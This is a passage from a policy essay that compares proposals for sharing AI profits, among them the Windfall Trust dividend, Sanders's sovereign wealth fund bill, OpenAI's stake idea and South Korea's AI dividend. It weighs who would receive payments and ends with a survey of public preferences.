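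Yelizarova, one of the Windfall Trust's founding researchers, argues for a regular worldwide dividend. Each person would have a lasting legal claim to it, receive the money and decide how to spend it. Payments would begin in the poorest communities and spread as the money grew. She bases the claim partly on shared knowledge and partly on everyone's exposure to the economic upheaval that AI may bring. The second reason is close to an argument for compensating risk, since people would have the claim before they had lost anything. The recipients would be the same if the danger were death instead of unemployment.

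Paying the poorest first is a defensible order for a risk claim too, provided the fund eventually reaches everybody else.

Yelizarova also draws a warning from the 1990s, when Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Many people needed cash and sold their vouchers cheaply to brokers, which helped create the country's oligarchs. Czechoslovakia's vouchers worked better, which she attributes to a public information campaign and a steadier economy. A fund should probably forbid people from selling their right to future payments. Otherwise, if the girl had a right to $42 a year for life, someone would soon offer her father $50 for all of it.

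The Windfall Trust doesn't yet have a fund to pay anyone from. Yelizarova suggests several sources of money, including shares in AI companies, national taxes, and charges on firms that replace much of their workforce with AI, but admits that all of them face serious resistance.

### Help for countries

Research on "benefit-sharing" treats countries as the recipients more often than individuals. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, by Clare, Manning and Dennis, summarises work at GovAI, an AI policy research organisation. It describes how leading AI states and companies could share money, access to finished AI systems, or the means of building them, such as computing power and training.

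The motive for sharing might be to speed up growth in poor countries or make them less dependent on foreign technology. It might also be to serve the giver's own interests. The United States, for example, could subsidise its models abroad to win customers away from China, or offer them only to governments that adopted common safety rules.

In Azerbaijan, a ministry would probably receive the computers and decide who used them. That can be sensible development policy, since nobody can divide a data centre among ten million people, but it is much less suitable as compensation, which shouldn't depend on the recipient's foreign policy.

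Providing technology as compensation could also add to the danger. Clare and colleagues warn that spreading advanced AI might help people develop biological weapons or carry out surveillance. An interior ministry might use it to find its critics, even if ordinary people also got cheaper chatbots. Money carries less of this risk and gives recipients more freedom, but Clare and colleagues expect companies to resist sharing their profits.

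*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford working paper, combines sharing money with transferring technology and keeping dangerous capabilities from spreading. It also sets out what "Global Majority" states, roughly those outside the rich West, would need in order to be ready. Readiness matters for transferring technology, because a country needs reliable electricity to run a computing centre. But a readiness test for compensation would exclude people in the least prepared countries, who are in as much danger as anyone else.

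Yelizarova is one of their co-authors, so the same researcher can support payments to individuals and help for states. Both frameworks are research proposals that don't bind any government or company.

### Half the shares for Americans

The most detailed national plan is the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), a bill that Bernie Sanders, a left-wing senator from Vermont, introduced in the US Senate on 18 June. It would give the Treasury half of every AI company with yearly sales above $200 million, through a one-time tax paid in newly issued shares. His office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that paying out 5% of the fund's value could provide more than $1,000 a year for everyone in America.

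The Treasury would own the shares, and a seven-member commission would vote them. The president would choose the commissioners from lists supplied by congressional leaders, subject to Senate approval. Congress would decide how much to spend each year, up to the 5% limit, and how to divide it between cash and services such as health care and housing. No American would own a share or have a right to $1,000. Alaskans are in much the same position with their state's dividends, which the bill lists as a precedent.

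It isn't clear who would qualify. The US Senate bill provides for direct payments to "the American people", Sanders's office refers to everyone in America, and Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) describes the recipients as taxpayers. A Guatemalan farm worker in California or a child might count under one description but not another, so Congress would have to settle the question later.

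The opening findings of Sanders's bill state that AI's value comes from humanity's collective knowledge and conclude that the wealth "must benefit humanity". Yet the direct payments go only to Americans. An Azerbaijani poet whose poems helped train a model would get nothing, so the choice of recipients fits poorly with Sanders's own argument. In his defence, American voters elected him to represent them, and other countries can tax AI profits too. But O'Keefe and colleagues point out that many countries would be unable to, and Azerbaijan, for example, has no leading AI company to tax.

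The money may also be slow to arrive. The fund couldn't sell its shares, so Sanders expects the payments to come from company dividends. Munis (2026) notes in *Make AI work for ordinary people* that OpenAI and Anthropic were not profitable when Sanders introduced the bill.

Sanders addresses catastrophic risk in a separate bill, which he and Representative Greg Casar unveiled in September. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). This separation is consistent, because someone who thinks nobody should take a risk has little reason to put a price on it. But if the ban fails, people outside the United States have no claim under his other bill.

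Sanders's wealth fund bill had no cosponsors in June. In August, the legislation tracker BillTrack50 showed that the bill had not moved past referral to the Senate Finance Committee. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, the bill will lapse and Sanders will have to reintroduce it.

### OpenAI's fund and South Korea's dividend

OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund in a 2026 policy plan. Roll Call quotes the company as wanting to give "every citizen" a stake in the growth that AI brings, including people who own no investments. According to Yelizarova, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had already proposed in 2021 that large companies give shares to a public fund that would pay all US citizens.

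Altman told Sanders that he supported public ownership but not a 50% stake. In July the Financial Times reported that he had floated a 5% stake in each of the leading AI companies, according to Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (2026). The National puts OpenAI's private valuation at about $850 billion, so a 5% stake would be worth about $42.5 billion. If a fund paid out 5% of that each year, each American would get about $6 a year. If the fund paid everyone in the world instead, each person would get 26 cents.

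President Trump likes the general idea and said in June that the American public could become "a partner" in AI companies, but his officials want different recipients. Munis cites a report that the commerce secretary favours a national wealth fund, while the treasury secretary would put the shares into Trump Accounts, investment accounts for American children. Trump ordered plans for a national fund in 2025, but none existed by June 2026, according to Columbia Gorge News. OpenAI's fund remains a proposal, and nobody has settled who would run it.

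South Korea's presidential policy chief suggested an "AI dividend" that would give citizens a share of the profits from the country's AI and semiconductor industries. The National reports that the suggestion caused a fierce debate. The dividend appears to be only an idea so far, and it is undecided who would own the money or what form payments would take. Much of the profit would come from chip makers such as Samsung and SK Hynix, which supply AI companies abroad. A risk levy on developers alone would miss these suppliers, even though developers couldn't build dangerous systems without chips.

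### When the regulator owns the shares

The British magazine Prospect objects that a government with hundreds of billions of dollars in AI shares would want the companies to succeed and would hesitate to regulate them. Altman might think it worthwhile to give up a 5% stake if that protected his company from strict rules. Prospect compares this to Norway, which has an otherwise good environmental record but still licenses oil and gas projects in the Arctic. *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) raises the same conflict of interest.

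If a new safety rule delayed the most powerful models and reduced the value of AI companies by 10%, the Sanders fund would lose $700 billion, and its yearly payments would fall by about $100 per American. The value that Jones uses for an American life implies that cutting each person's risk of death by a tenth of a percentage point is worth about $10,000 per person, so the rule could easily be worth having. But voters would notice the smaller payments without noticing that the rule had prevented a catastrophe.

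Sanders replies that the public would have votes as well as money. The commission would put representatives on company boards, and other shareholders couldn't sue them for placing public safety above profit. Commissioners couldn't own AI shares or have worked for an AI company in the previous two years. The commission would have to publish its votes, and nobody could use the fund to bail out a failing company.

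These rules deal well with commissioners' private interests, but they do less about the conflict of interest in Congress, which would write the safety laws while counting on the dividend. A non-voting stake, which O'Keefe and colleagues prefer for legal reasons, would be worse in this respect, because the public would have an interest in the profits but no power over the companies.

Governments already have an interest in company profits. The US federal government taxes them at 21%, so it collects more when AI companies earn more. If it also owned half the shares, its part of each dollar of taxable profit would rise from about 21 cents to about 60, making its existing conflict of interest much larger.

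Norway partly protects itself by investing its oil money in thousands of companies around the world. The Sanders fund couldn't do that, because it would have to keep its AI shares to keep its votes. A compensation fund has less need for votes, so it could gradually sell its AI shares, buy a wide range of others, and leave safety to a regulator with no role in the payments.

### $1,000 or $42

The plans fill the roles in very different ways:

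| Plan | Claim-holder | Who decides | Payee | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | The distributor | Its managers or trustees, perhaps with company influence | Not settled | Depends on the distributor |
| Windfall Trust dividend | Each person | Each person, over the spending | Individuals, poorest first | Better-off people, at least at first |
| GovAI and Oxford frameworks | No one yet | Mostly governments and companies | Mostly countries | People whose governments pass nothing on |
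| Sanders bill | The US Treasury | A commission votes the shares, and Congress spends the money | People in the United States, or services for them | About 96% of humanity |
| OpenAI's fund | US citizens, through a stake | Not settled | US citizens | Everyone else |
| Korean AI dividend | Not settled | Not settled | South Korean citizens | Everyone else |

The national plans pay people in the country that can tax the AI companies, although the risk argument applies to everyone alive. Sanders's $350 billion a year comes to about $1,000 for each American, but only $42 per person if it is shared equally among everyone in the world. Americans would then receive about $14.5 billion in total, and an American family of four would get $169 instead of $4,000, so Congress seems unlikely to vote for a global split.

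As a compromise, the fund could send a tenth of the money abroad. Each American would give up about $100 a year, but each person abroad would get only $4.40 a year, and delivering each yearly payment directly might cost about $4. The fund would have to combine several years' shares into one payment or find a much cheaper way to deliver them.

In *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, Nayebi (2025) models how productive AI would have to become to pay for a transfer worth 11% of US output. If the government captured a third of AI profits instead of about 15%, the required productivity on tasks that AI can automate would fall from 5.6 times today's level to 3.2 times. Going from a third to full nationalisation would reduce it by much less. Nayebi deliberately does not specify who would receive the transfer, which is reasonable in a model of public finance. But dividing the same sum among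 everyone alive, instead of only Americans, would make each payment about 24 times smaller.

The United States could still pay both kinds of claim. An American might receive a dividend as a part-owner of the companies and a smaller sum as one of the people they endanger. The girl would have only the second claim, and paying dividends to Americans would not satisfy it.

### What 1,041 people wanted

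The Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* reports a 2026 survey, run with the Windfall Trust, of 1,041 people in 64 countries. When asked why AI's benefits should be shared, 46% chose the shared knowledge behind AI, 32% chose compensation for lost jobs, and 13% chose companies' use of people's data. None of these reasons concerns the risk of catastrophe, so the survey is better evidence about how people want to receive money than about who has a claim to compensation for that risk.

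When asked what they wanted for their own community if AI automated many jobs, 57% of respondents chose free public services and only 10% chose cash. But when asked how a global AI fund should deliver its resources, 67% chose cash sent straight to people, and 9% chose government grants or better public services.

The Collective Intelligence Project suspects that people want public services but don't trust public institutions to provide them. Other answers support this. About 56% of respondents distrusted their government to do what is right, and corruption was the most common worry about a fund, at 49%.

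Distrust is probably only part of the explanation, though. About 27% of respondents trusted their government at least somewhat. Even if everyone who chose the government option came from this group, two thirds of it would still have chosen something else.

Respondents may have thought that different bodies should do different jobs. A person can want their town to run a good clinic but think that a distant global fund should just send money. The wording may also have affected their answers, because the government option combined grants to governments, which many people dislike, with better services, which most people want. At least 24% of respondents must have chosen both services for their community and cash from the fund, so the contrast doesn't come only from two groups with opposite preferences.

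Respondents didn't necessarily want equal shares. If money was short, 55% preferred to give more to fewer people in real need, and 64% would begin in the poorest regions, even where AI had not caused the poverty. For a worldwide fund, 69% wanted a large representative council. More people wanted experts on it (48%) than elected members (34%), and only 11% wanted governments to appoint its members.

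The Collective Intelligence Project associates compensation with temporary help that is conditional on harm. That describes payments for lost jobs fairly well. Compensation paid in advance for AI risk would go to everyone, employed or not, though it might also be temporary, ending when the danger did.

The sample has serious limits, which the Collective Intelligence Project acknowledges. It averages about 16 people per country. Two thirds of respondents were under 35, and they tended to live in cities and spend a lot of time online. The researchers recruited them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, so respondents already had internet access and a way to receive money. The roughly 400 million adults with neither an account nor a phone had no chance to answer, and a fund would find it hardest to send cash to them.
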